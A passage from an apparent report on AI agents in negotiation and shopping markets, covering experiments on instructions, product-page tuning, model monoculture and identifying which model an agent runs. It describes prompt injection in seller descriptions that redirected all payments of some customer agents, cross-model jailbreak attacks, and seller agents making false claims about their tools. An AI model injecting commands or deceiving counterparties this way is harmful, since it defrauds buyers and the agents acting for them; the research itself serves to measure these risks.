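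The target's instructions still affected how much the other side earned. In the *Advancing AI Negotiations* regression for the rental contract, an agent earned about 650 points more against a counterpart rated 100 for warmth than against one rated 0. The average was about 1,900 points. Among completed deals the difference was only 168 points, so most of it came from deals being easier to reach with warm counterparts. A counterparty that had rehearsed only against friendly copies would overestimate its chance of reaching a deal.

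### Tone and asking price in Project Deal

Anthropic's marketplace, Project Deal, gives a different impression. In December 2025, 69 employees took part, each with a $100 budget. In their interviews, some asked for a friendly agent and others for one that would bargain hard. Nobody could intervene once the agents started trading.

In two of the four parallel markets, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. This let Anthropic compare the effect of the model with the effect of asking for aggressive bargaining, and the table shows both. The *p*-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. The last column gives rough 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published estimates and *p*-values.

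| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions | Interval for aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (*p* = 0.057) | +5.2 points (*p* = 0.43) | −8 to +18 points |
| Price the seller gets | +$2.68 (*p* = 0.030) | +$0.95 (*p* = 0.275) | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Price the buyer pays | −$2.45 (*p* = 0.015) | +$0.56 (*p* = 0.778) | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |

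The mean price was $20.05, so the model's effect on price was more than a tenth of a typical sale. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each (*p* = 0.001). In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than instructions. The point estimates support this, but the intervals are wide enough that aggressive instructions could have saved a buyer $3 an item, more than Opus saved. The seller's $0.95 needs extra caution because Anthropic says it comes from a regression on the share of the gap between asking and minimum price, and such a regression wouldn't ordinarily produce a dollar figure.

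The evidence for the two effects also differs. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but participants chose their own bargaining style, and Claude read the interviews to decide who had asked for aggression. People who want a tough agent may own different things or value them differently.

Before any adjustment, aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, almost all of it because their asking prices were about $26 higher on average. Adjusting for asking price is the right way to isolate the effect of tone, but an asking price is also an instruction. Project Deal therefore suggests that the numbers in a principal's instructions matter more than the tone the principal asks for. The agents did still follow instructions about tone. When one participant asked his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, it did so in every post.

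A counterparty preparing for such a market should focus on finding the right model and rehearsing against a range of asking prices and limits. Describing the copy as friendly or tough may matter less. *LLM Rationalis?* provides a different kind of evidence for this. In the house sale, changing deadlines and alternatives often did not change prices, which the paper attributes to models settling on fixed points regardless of their leverage and using few distinct strategies.

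### A used car and hundreds of authors

The strongest evidence that instructions matter comes from *Agentic Interactions*, a paper by Imas, Lee and Misra that was circulating by the end of 2025. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal was worth $4,000 to the two sides together.

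All participants had the same goal. Each participant's bonus was the average surplus of their two agents divided by 1,000, so always taking half the surplus earned $2. Participants could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting. For comparison, other people negotiated over the same car without agents.

According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026), agents built on the same technology got results at least as dispersed as those of the human negotiators. Some of that spread would occur even with identical instructions, because a model's replies vary from run to run. To separate the instruction writers' influence from chance, the researchers matched each agent with different opponents, and found that an agent's results varied with who had written its instructions. The writers' personality and demographic characteristics helped substantially to explain the results,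 although the agents weren't given this information.

In slides on the study, which don't name the model, Imas and colleagues report that personal characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation. Embeddings of the instructions, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, explained 63%. The 63% figure may be too high if the researchers didn't test it on new instructions, because embeddings contain many numbers and can fit chance differences in the data.

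If the figures are roughly right, knowing who the principal is helps a counterparty somewhat, but the agent's behavior depends mostly on instructions the counterparty can't see. A copy given one guess at those instructions could therefore be a poor stand-in for the real agent. The counterparty would do better to collect instructions from many people than to write them all itself, because those it wrote would all reflect its own habits.

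### What could reconcile the results

The experiments' results probably differ partly because a wider range of instructions should produce a wider range of results. In Project Deal, one company used a common process to turn interviews of less than ten minutes into system prompts. In the other two experiments, hundreds of people wrote instructions directly to the model, including someone in the MIT competition who was trying to lose.

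The stakes explain less, because they were small in all three cases: a few dollars' bonus in the car experiment, household items with a median price of $12 in Project Deal, and prizes such as public recognition and free training at MIT in the competition. The aims of the people writing the instructions differed more. Participants in the car experiment and the MIT competition were trying to score well and could test their drafts, while some of the Anthropic employees in Project Deal wanted to be pleasant to their colleagues. A company that writes and tests instructions for its purchasing agent may be more like those participants, and a person who gives a shopping agent one sentence may be more like the employees. The market could also have weakened the effect of tone in Project Deal, since an agent that met a stubborn seller could buy from someone else.

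The choice of measure can change the answer completely, even within a single set of data. In the chair sale, the results of individual negotiations had a standard deviation of about $30.70. Averaging 392 of them leaves a standard error of 30.70/√392, or $1.55. The agents' averages had a standard deviation of $4.59, so the spread that reflects real differences between agents is roughly

√(4.59² − 1.55²) ≈ $4.32.

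Differences in instructions account for nearly 90% of the variation in agents' averages (4.32²/4.59²), but about 2% of the variation in single negotiations (4.32²/30.70²). The rest of the variation in single negotiations comes from whether the agent was buying or selling, whom it faced, and chance.

Anthropic estimated the effect of tone from the prices of single items, where even a real effect is hard to detect. If the 63% in the car experiment refers to each author's average result, it should be compared with the 90%, and the two studies hardly conflict. To compare them fairly, both experiments would need to report the same measure.

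They also differ on how much the model matters. According to Imas's slides, better models made little difference, while in Project Deal Opus clearly beat Haiku. Both could be right, because if the researchers gave both buyers and sellers the better model, neither side would gain an advantage and the average split might not change. Anthropic's mixed markets, by contrast, put stronger and weaker models against each other.

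### Different results, the same weakness

The three experiments show how an agent's instructions change its average result. None of them directly measured whether the instructions change which of a counterparty's scripts does best against the agent, which is what a rehearsing counterparty most wants to know.

Let *e*(*s*, *i*) be the counterparty's average surplus from script *s* against an agent with instructions *i*. The gain from using a rehearsed script *r* instead of a plain one *p* is

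Δ(*i*) = *e*(*r*, *i*) − *e*(*p*, *i*).

The plain result *e*(*p*, *i*) can vary widely between agents while Δ(*i*) stays positive for all of them. In the invented sale, suppose the seller tries its two scripts on buyers' agents that run the same model under four sets of instructions. The percentages are acceptance rates.

| Buyer's instructions | Firm $60 | Open at $95, settle at $70 | Gain from the anchor |
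|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | $19.00 (95%) | $27.00 (90%) | $8.00 |
| Neutral | $16.00 (80%) | $22.50 (75%) | $6.50 |
| Tough | $10.00 (50%) | $13.50 (45%) | $3.50 |
| Neutral, but disregard openings above $80 | $16.00 (80%) | $3.00 (10%) | −$13.00 |

The tough agent gives the seller only about half as much as the friendly one, yet the anchor is the better script against both. A study of these three agents' average results would find large differences between authors, but a seller who rehearsed against any one agent would still pick the right script for the other two.

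The last two neutral agents, by contrast, have indistinguishable results against the firm script, but one extra sentence makes the anchor a costly mistake. So whether two agents have similar average results doesn't determine whether a tactic will carry over from one to the other.

The seller can profit from the anchor even if some agents don't share the weakness. If the first three types are equally common, the seller gains an average of $6.00 by using the anchor against them. When a share *w* of all buyers has the extra sentence, the average gain is 6(1 − *w*) − 13*w*, or 6 − 19*w*, which stays positive until *w* reaches about 32%. A seller who can spot the protected buyers in time to switch to the firm script can profit from the anchor at an even higher share.

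Inject+Voss did well against nearly two hundred sets of instructions, so some gain of this kind probably carried over between them. The published averages don't show how many opponents were like the last row of the table. Each pair of agents met only once in each role, so there is no way to tell a resistant opponent from a lucky one. Vaccaro and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when a statistical model with separate effects for individual agents and for pairs failed to converge.

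Researchers could settle this by repeating the matches, running the rehearsed tactic and an ordinary agent 100 times each against each of the 196 opponents, in both roles. In the chair sale, that would take 78,400 negotiations and cost about $70 at the 2025 prices. The gain against each opponent would have a standard error of around $3, in a negotiation worth $80. The same test on a current model would cost more but would show directly how often a principal's private instructions protect against a tactic that somebody found without seeing them.

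## Product pages and offers tuned to AI shopping agents

Many buying agents never haggle. A person asks for toothpaste or a data tool, and the agent reads a list of offers, picks one and pays. Sellers then compete through the page, its wording, and how quickly an offer arrives. Rehearsal is simpler than in bargaining. The seller shows a page to a rented copy of the model a few hundred times, counts how often it picks the product, and repeats the test with a changed page.

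### A mock shop with shuffled shelves

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an online shop to measure what makes an AI agent choose one product over another. Between trials, they shuffled the products' positions on the page, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Random tagging let them separate a tag's effect on sales from the effect of the product's quality.

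They then fitted a statistical model that gives each product a score, adding up the effects of its position, tags, price, rating and reviews. The chance that the agent picks a product is proportional to the exponential of its score. If a change adds β to the score of a product that the agent picks with probability *p*, the new probability is

*p* exp(β) / (1 − *p* + *p* exp(β)).

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag adds 1.06 to the log-odds that the agent picks a product, which multiplies the odds by about 2.89. A product that the agent picked 10% of the time would then be picked 24.3% of the time. The table shows the new probability after various changes, each starting from 10%. The last two rows are calculated from the published coefficients.

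| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating up by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price cut of 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

All three models responded in the direction a sensible shopper would, but a 0.1-point rise in rating increased sales more than a 10% price cut. With GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a seller whose rating rose by 0.1 could charge 67% more without losing sales.

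Position on the page also mattered. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving from the second row to the first was worth about as much to a seller as being able to double its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was worth only as much as being able to raise the price by 17%. Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped, and the bias remained when they read a plain text list instead of a web page.

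These models date from 2025. A later poster for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and again reports position effects that differ between models. Allouah and colleagues also found that newer agents do better when one product is clearly the best, but that a model update can drastically change which products sell. A page tuned to one version may therefore lose its advantage at the next update. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a separate web shop, and found that agents' choices shifted predictably and substantially.

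### One rewritten description

Sellers can't give themselves a badge or a place in the top row, but they write their own descriptions. To test how much a rewritten description changes sales, Allouah and colleagues ran 200 trials with eight products and recorded how often the agent bought each one. They picked one product at random from those with any sales. A second model, such as GPT-4.1, then acted as the seller's adviser. It received the page, the product's features and every competitor's market share, and rewrote that product's description. Its instructions ruled out invented features and irrelevant keywords. The researchers then repeated the same 200 trials, with the same shuffles, using the new description.

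The table gives the change in market share in percentage points. The intervals treat the published margins as standard errors.

| Buyer's model | Average gain | Rough 95% interval | Largest gain reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.69 | 0.2 to 5.2 | 15.4 (toilet paper) |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.64 | 3.1 to 8.2 | 21.8 (mousepad) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.83 | 2.1 to 7.5 | 23.6 (iPhone cover) |

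The change wasn't statistically significant in 75% of the combinations of product category and buyer's model, but the new description may still have made a difference in those cases. If a product starts with a 15% share, two sets of 200 trials can reliably detect only gains of about 11 points or more, roughly twice the largest of the three averages. The largest gains are probably somewhat inflated, because they are the best of many noisy results.

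The adviser also had only one attempt at its description and didn't test it on the buyer. A seller with a rented copy could test several versions, revise them and choose the best, so the averages probably understate what rehearsal would achieve against the same models. However, they may overstate it if competing sellers rewrite their pages too.

### One page for every visitor

A seller can edit a product page once and every visiting agent will see the change, while a seller that bargains has to apply its tactic again in each conversation and respond to whatever the other agent writes. Testing a page also takes less work, because each practice run is a single choice instead of a conversation of up to ten turns. If the average gain against GPT-4.1 carried over to a real shop, one edit would bring the seller about 56 more sales per thousand visits by GPT-4.1 agents.

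The drawback is that agents running different models all read the same page. Suppose a new description gains 20 points with a model that accounts for 30% of visits and loses 5 points with all the others. The average gain is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5 = 2.5 points, so a seller who rehearsed against only the first model would expect eight times the true benefit. The page is also public, so the platform can inspect it and competitors can copy what works.

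In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, Yash Kanoria, one of the mock shop's designers, called the product listing companies' main lever in the short run and suggested that they could write one version for people and another for AI agents. Some sellers already adapt their pages to AI. The Information described how the e-commerce consultant David Khandrius used to cram a stroller's Amazon title with search terms, but now prefers a title like "foldable compact travel stroller", with conversational phrases in the description. He was responding to changes in Amazon's search algorithm rather than testing pages on simulated shoppers.

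### Information and quirks

A rewritten page can sell more because it includes more useful information. For example, adding a stroller's folded dimensions helps both seller and buyer if the buyer wants one that fits in an aircraft's overhead locker, because an agent can then find a suitable product it would otherwise have missed.

Other changes help only the seller. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which assertive or promotional wording multiplied an agent's use of a software tool, even when the competing tools did exactly the same thing and the wording could not have led the agent to a better one.

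The mock shop's gains could come from either source. The adviser wasn't supposed to invent features, but the experiment had no independent measure of which product was right for the customer. A seller or auditor could separate the two by giving a rented copy a checked fact sheet on all eight products. If the new description still raises sales when the copy already has every relevant fact, that part of the gain comes from a quirk. This test would work only if the copy used the fact sheet.

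Platform badges are harder to classify. The "Overall Pick" tag carried no information in the mock shop, because the researchers assigned it at random. In a real shop, it may reflect sales or returns that the agent can't see, so the agent could reasonably give it weight. A seller who faked the tag would be deceiving the agent.

### When every seller rewrites

Allouah and colleagues changed one product description at a time. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported an experiment in which ten sellers repeatedly rewrote their descriptions, with newer models as both buyers and sellers. The products were real software tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram. Before opening the market, the researchers ran every tool on 30 products or accounts and recorded which of 12 facts it returned, so they knew which tools could answer each of 360 questions.

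An AI agent represented each tool. It saw a sample of the tool's real output, all the current descriptions, and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the last round. Its only objective was to get its tool chosen more often, and it could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds. The buyers were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, and Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, and they chose based only on the descriptions.

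With the vendors' original descriptions, buyers picked a tool that could answer the question for 87% to 89% of the Amazon questions and 74% to 80% of the Instagram ones. The sellers then began to claim more, including that their tools returned facts they usually failed to return. When the sellers ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, this did buyers little harm. The buyers' success rate never ended more than seven percentage points below its starting level, and it rose in 11 of 16 markets. Most of the added claims were true, and they helped buyers match a question to a suitable tool.

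Sellers running Gemini 3.8 Flash went much further. About half of what their descriptions promised was missing from the sample output the sellers had seen. One tool, a database of sellers' contact details, couldn't answer any of the questions, and buyers chose it only in rounds when its description presented it as a tool for collecting product data. Sellers also copied the most popular descriptions until the descriptions were nearly identical. Buyers' success rate fell to about 30% on Amazon, where random choice would have achieved 28%, and to 40% on Instagram.

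With little other information to use, the buyers chose the first tool listed for 61% to 79% of the questions, compared with 8% to 25% in the other markets. The mock shop's scoring model helps explain this difference. Position adds a fixed amount to a product's score, which rarely changes the choice when one product is far ahead but often decides it when the scores are otherwise almost equal.

The best tool often lost business even where buyers did well. Its share of the Amazon choices started at about 63% and ended at 49% when the sellers ran GPT-5.6 Sol. That 49% is an average of two very different results, 90% of Claude Code's choices and 8% of Codex's. The descriptions developed separately in each market, so the buyers' preferences may not explain the whole difference.

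The experiment made false claims more profitable than they might be in a real shop, because buyers couldn't see a tool's name or popularity and the session ended with their first choice. Outside the experiment, an agent that got no answer could try another tool and avoid the first one in future. But the sellers in the experiment also had no private copy of the buyer and no memory of earlier rounds. A seller with a rented copy could test many descriptions before publishing any.

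### False credentials and injected commands

False claims can also reach agents that talk to sellers before buying. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items, plus one or two features such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched the market, read the businesses' names and descriptions, messaged some of them, and paid for one of the offers it received.

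The researchers had some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. They tried fake awards, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors and two strengths of prompt injection. The results, all for models released by autumn 2025, varied widely:

| Customer's model | Response to manipulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually unaffected by any tactic |
| GPT-4.1 | Mostly resistant |
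| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly resistant, but somewhat vulnerable to the stronger injection |
| GPT-4o | Prompt injection redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | The same, and fake awards and popularity also worked |

The prompt injection figures in the last two rows come from a companion article, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*. According to one of its captions, GPT-4.1 is much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which contradicts the paper. The chart covers GPT-4o, so the caption probably names the wrong model.

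A seller who doesn't know which model a customer uses could still put the stronger injection on its page. The seller would lose little with models that ignore the injection, unless agents using those models avoid businesses that try it or the platform removes the page.

### Whoever answers first

The agents that resisted manipulation could still favour a seller for replying quickly. Microsoft reports how often each model accepted the first, second and third offer it received:

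| Customer's model | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that responds first. The mildest case they report is below that range, with GPT-4.1 taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% when hiring contractors, a ratio of 4.5.

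The ratios are also very imprecise. Every percentage in the table is a whole number of fifteenths, which suggests that each model made only about 15 purchases. If so, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio of 14 to 1 depends on a single purchase from the third business. The evidence that models prefer the first offer is much stronger. An agent choosing at random among three offers would have about a 0.03% chance of taking the first at least 12 times out of 15, as GPT-OSS-20B did. GPT-4.1's result is weaker evidence, since random choice would produce a preference at least as strong about 3% of the time.

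Many of these agents paid before other offers had arrived, which differs from the anchoring seen in bargaining, where an opening number affects the later price. The effect also doesn't depend on a business's place in the search results. With three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among the three places in the list. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did strongly prefer certain positions in the mock shop, but that test involved more products and thousands of choices, so it could detect effects that wouldn't show up in 15 purchases.

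Taking the first offer costs the customer money only if another offer is better. Suppose that in the invented sale one seller immediately offers the item at $75 and another offers it at $60 a minute later. If the buyer's agent has a limit of $80 and doesn't wait, the customer pays $15 too much.

Another experiment in the same market suggests that such losses occur. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total surplus fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor offers that arrived early. Confusion from the longer list could also explain some of the decline. They didn't test how much worse a fast offer can be than its competitors' offers and still win. A seller with a rented copy could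 find out by raising the price of the first offer until the copy starts to wait for others.

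## How one weakness becomes a loss for everyone on the same model

A seller pays for rehearsal once and can then use the resulting script on every buyer whose agent runs the same model. Suppose the seller expects *N* encounters with buyers' agents, and a share *s* of those agents run the model it has studied. The rehearsed script earns *g* more per encounter than the seller's ordinary one, and the search for it costs a fixed amount *F*. Rehearsal pays when

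*N* × *s* × *g* > *F*.

In the invented sale, *g* is $6.50, the seller's gain from switching from a firm $60 to the anchored script. Suppose *F* is $5,100, with $5,000 for a specialist's time and $100 for practice runs. Tabacof and Joglekar paid 7 cents a negotiation for frontier models, and at that price $100 buys about 1,400 runs. The seller breaks even after about 785 encounters with the model (5,100/6.50).

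| Share of buyers on the model | Buyers needed to break even | Days needed at 100 buyers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 785 | 8 |
| 40% | 1,960 | 20 |
| 4% | 19,600 | 196 |

The number of days matters because the script may stop working when buyers move to a new version of the model. Most of the cost is labour, so cheaper access to the model would hardly change these numbers. But if a program did the specialist's work and only the $100 in fees remained, the seller would break even after 16 encounters.

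### One search for many sellers

Suppose a thousand sellers each meet a thousand buyers, and 40% of the buyers' agents run the same model. Each seller could earn an extra $6.50 from each of those 400 buyers, or $2,600 in total. That is less than the search costs, so no seller would rehearse alone. But a consultant could do the search once and recover the cost by charging each seller $5.10 for the script.

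Of the million buyers, 400,000 would then meet the anchored script. Sellers would gain $2.6 million and these buyers would lose $3.4 million, more than half of the $6.4 million surplus they would otherwise have had. The $0.8 million difference is the surplus lost in 20,000 extra failed deals. The loss averages $8.50 per affected buyer, and most would still get the item for less than their limit, so few would have reason to complain.

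Some of the search can be reused for other models. Huang and colleagues used the same library of 30,000 coffee-market strategies on three different models. At 7 cents a negotiation, running the whole library once against a fourth model would cost about $2,100, plus the cost of retesting the strategies that seemed to work.

If buyers spread themselves evenly over ten models that each needed a separate search, a seller would need about 7,850 buyers before one search paid for itself. That would protect buyers from small sellers but do little against the consultant, whose costs would rise from half a cent per buyer to about five cents.

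### Losses that arrive together

Sharing a model also changes how losses spread. Suppose each model has a 20% chance of having a weakness that sellers can find and exploit. The table compares a market where every buyer uses the same model with one where buyers are split equally among ten models whose weaknesses are independent.

| | One shared model | Ten independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some buyers are vulnerable | 20% | 89% |
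| Chance that at least half are | 20% | 3.3% |
| Chance that all are | 20% | 0.00001% |
| Average share of buyers who are vulnerable | 20% | 20% |

The 89% chance that at least one of the ten models is weak is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, and the chance that all ten are weak is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The share of vulnerable buyers has the same average in both markets, but its standard deviation is 40 percentage points with one model and about 13 with ten.

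Someone making a single purchase faces a 20% risk whether or not other buyers use the same model. But sharing a model matters to a company with hundreds of purchasing agents, or to an insurer that covers many such companies, because either all the agents incur losses or none do.

Shared weaknesses can also make a bad deal look normal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one model can fail on the same input, and that their agreement then looks like reliability. A buyer who checks a $70 price against what other buyers' agents paid might find $70 typical because the same script worked on all of those agents. Asking a second copy of the model to review the deal may not help either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that in software development, models from the same source tend to introduce, overlook and fail to test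 for the same flaws.

The effects could grow over time. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies language-model agents in financial markets, where similar agents act repeatedly and their errors can compound. Errors might also compound in ordinary sales if agents treat past prices as evidence of a fair price, because the $70 deals would then raise the prices that later buyers accept.

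### Why a searching opponent raises the average

Researchers have studied shared algorithms mostly in areas such as hiring and lending, under the name *algorithmic monoculture*. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). They showed that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because everyone using it makes the same mistakes.

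*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a quick comparison with farmers who all plant one crop doesn't settle whether monoculture is bad. It also questions whether monoculture makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere. The equal averages in the table above support some caution, because sharing a model doesn't by itself make more buyers vulnerable.

In bargaining, unlike hiring, the other side profits from the errors and can choose where to look for them. If a search succeeds only with probability *p*, it pays when *p* × *N* × *s* × *g* exceeds *F*. For a seller with 5,000 buyers who all use one model, a search with a 20% chance of success has an expected gain of 0.2 × 5,000 × $6.50, or $6,500, so the seller searches. If the buyers are split evenly among ten models, the expected gain from studying any one of them is $650, so the seller doesn't search.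 Sharing one model therefore raises the average share of buyers who lose money from zero to 20%.

### Ten models may not be ten separate targets

The figures for ten models depend on their weaknesses being independent, which is probably too optimistic an assumption. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence from many pairs of models that errors become more correlated as models become more capable. Companies also train models on one another's outputs, a practice called *distillation*, which can pass on weaknesses along with skills.

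Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured how many different attacks it takes to make every model in a group comply with requests for harmful content. They did not test bargaining. Their program searched for text that, when added to a request, made as many models as possible comply. It then set those models aside and searched for new text that worked on the rest. The table shows the average number of attacks needed before and after the researchers trained the models on other models' outputs.

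| Group | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama model | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

If each model had needed its own attack, the numbers would have been eight and six. In a third group, of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of them fell by 15.0% after distillation, while their average individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. Testing each model separately would therefore have missed much of the change.

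These attackers could use the models' weights, which a seller renting a closed model can't do. The evidence from bargaining is also mixed, since the stubborn seller that Tabacof and Joglekar trained gained against a GPT buyer but not against Claude.

Even moderate correlation removes much of the benefit of variety. If *n* equally popular models each have a weakness with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the share of vulnerable buyers is

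√(*p*(1 − *p*)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)).

If ten models each have a 20% chance of having the weakness, with an invented correlation of 0.3 between them, the standard deviation of the share of models that have it is about 24 percentage points. It would be 13 for independent models and 40 for a single shared one. Adding more models would hardly reduce it further, because it never falls below about 22.

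### Identifying the model from its replies

The break-even formula assumes that the seller uses the new script only on the model it has studied. If the seller can't tell models apart, it has to use the script on everyone. Let *h* be the change in the seller's surplus per encounter with agents on other models. The average gain is then *sg* + (1 − *s*)*h*. In the invented sale, an agent told to disregard openings above $80 cost the anchoring seller $13. If 60% of buyers used models that resisted as strongly, the seller would lose an average of 0.6 × 13 − 0.4 × 6.50, or $5.20, per encounter. If it identified the model first, it would gain an average of $2.60.

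Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, identified hidden models through ordinary conversation. They asked the target a question that suited its job, such as a product comparison for a shopping assistant, and put the same question to a set of known models. They also gave the known models the first half of the target's answer to continue, and asked the target and the known models a follow-up question. Their guess was the known model whose responses were closest to the target's in wording and meaning.

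Li and colleagues tested 12 target models under 18 sets of instructions, including one for a shopping assistant. Their method identified the right model from 27 candidates 56% to 66% of the time with one opening question and 80.6% of the time with three. A random guess would be right about 4% of the time, and an older method, LLMmap, was right 36.6% of the time in the same test. LLMmap relies partly on suspicious-looking questions that safety filters can block, whereas two common filters blocked none of the new method's questions.

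Identifying the model costs about $0.044 per target, far less than the $6.50 a seller stands to gain. But it requires sending the target six messages, counting three opening questions and their follow-ups, which would be conspicuous in a short negotiation. A seller that deals with the same company repeatedly could spread them over several conversations. The candidates included no Claude models and few of the most expensive models from any company. Li and colleagues also warn that the method becomes less reliable when a service switches between models during a conversation.

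Mistakes matter most when the studied model is rare. Suppose a seller recognises the model 80% of the time but also mistakes other models for it 5% of the time, and each of these false matches again costs the seller $13. If 40% of buyers use the studied model, the seller gains an average of $1.69 per encounter. If only 4% do, it loses an average of $0.42, because most of the agents it identifies as the studied model are running something else.

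### Identifying a visitor from clicks and declared names

A website can identify which model is visiting without asking it any questions. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded the clicks, scrolls and key presses of 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, as they looked up facts on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. A classifier trained on these records identified the visiting model, mostly from the length of the pauses between actions.

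They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 only if the classifier finds every visit by a model and never names that model wrongly. The best score for a single model was 0.96. The average score across models and tasks was 0.27 after ten actions, 0.56 after 50 and about 0.75 for complete visits. A site may therefore be unable to identify the model until late in the visit.

The classifier's accuracy also depended on the software that connects the model to the browser. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained it with one program and tested it with another, accuracy fell almost to chance. Training on both brought it back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Adding random delays to the agent's actions, or telling every agent to follow the same browsing procedure, reduced the accuracy of the original classifier but not of one retrained on the altered behaviour.

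Identifying a visitor's model would remove one of the limits on tuning product pages. The description in the earlier example gained only 2.5 points on average because it made every model but one less likely to choose the product. A site that showed the description only to that one model would gain 6 points, and an auditor using a different model would see the ordinary page.

The seller may also be able to infer the model from the product, if the product's maker publishes which model it uses. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, used network and browser traces to distinguish six agent products from one another and from people and ordinary web crawlers, with 100% accuracy on their own test site. Three of the six ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the classifier was recognising the software around the model.

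Some agents identify themselves, and *A Whole New World* (2025) names OpenAI as a company that has published how sites can recognise its agents. A declared name isn't proof, because other software can copy it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the 30 products it examined don't tell users or third parties by default that they are AI.

Merchants' ability to detect AI agents lags well behind the research. In a survey described in PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage*, 51% of merchants could identify some AI visits, 37% lost track of such visits before the purchase, and 12% couldn't tell agents from people at all.

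### How concentrated the agents are

No public figure seems to exist for how many negotiating agents run each model. The nearest evidence covers general-purpose agents and visits to websites.

Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 widely used agents in their index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models as of 31 December 2025. This suggests that a counterparty could cover most products by studying three families, though each family contains several models. The index counts each product equally, however many people use it. It also leaves out agents built for one field, so it would exclude specialised negotiating software.

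Traffic figures from autumn 2026 are different. HUMAN Security, which sells bot-management tools, says that Meta's shopping agent Muse makes an average of 72% of the daily AI-agent requests it sees, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* article on brands and AI shopping. HUMAN started tracking Muse only on 22 September. It found that 84% of Muse's requests went to product and search pages. If 72% of buyers in the invented sale used one model, the seller would break even after about 1,090 buyers.

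Data from another vendor, the search-marketing company BrightEdge, point to a different leader. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Are Starting To Buy* reports that BrightEdge attributes 96% of the page requests AI agents make live on a person's behalf to OpenAI's ChatGPT-User. The two companies watch different sites and may count different things. Both count requests rather than buyers, and an agent can load fifty pages before buying one item.

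A seller would do better to measure the mix of agents among its own visitors, since that mix can depend on where it sells. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* article on the holiday season reports that Amazon has blocked Muse from its retail site, so a merchant there would rarely encounter Muse, even though it dominates HUMAN's figures.

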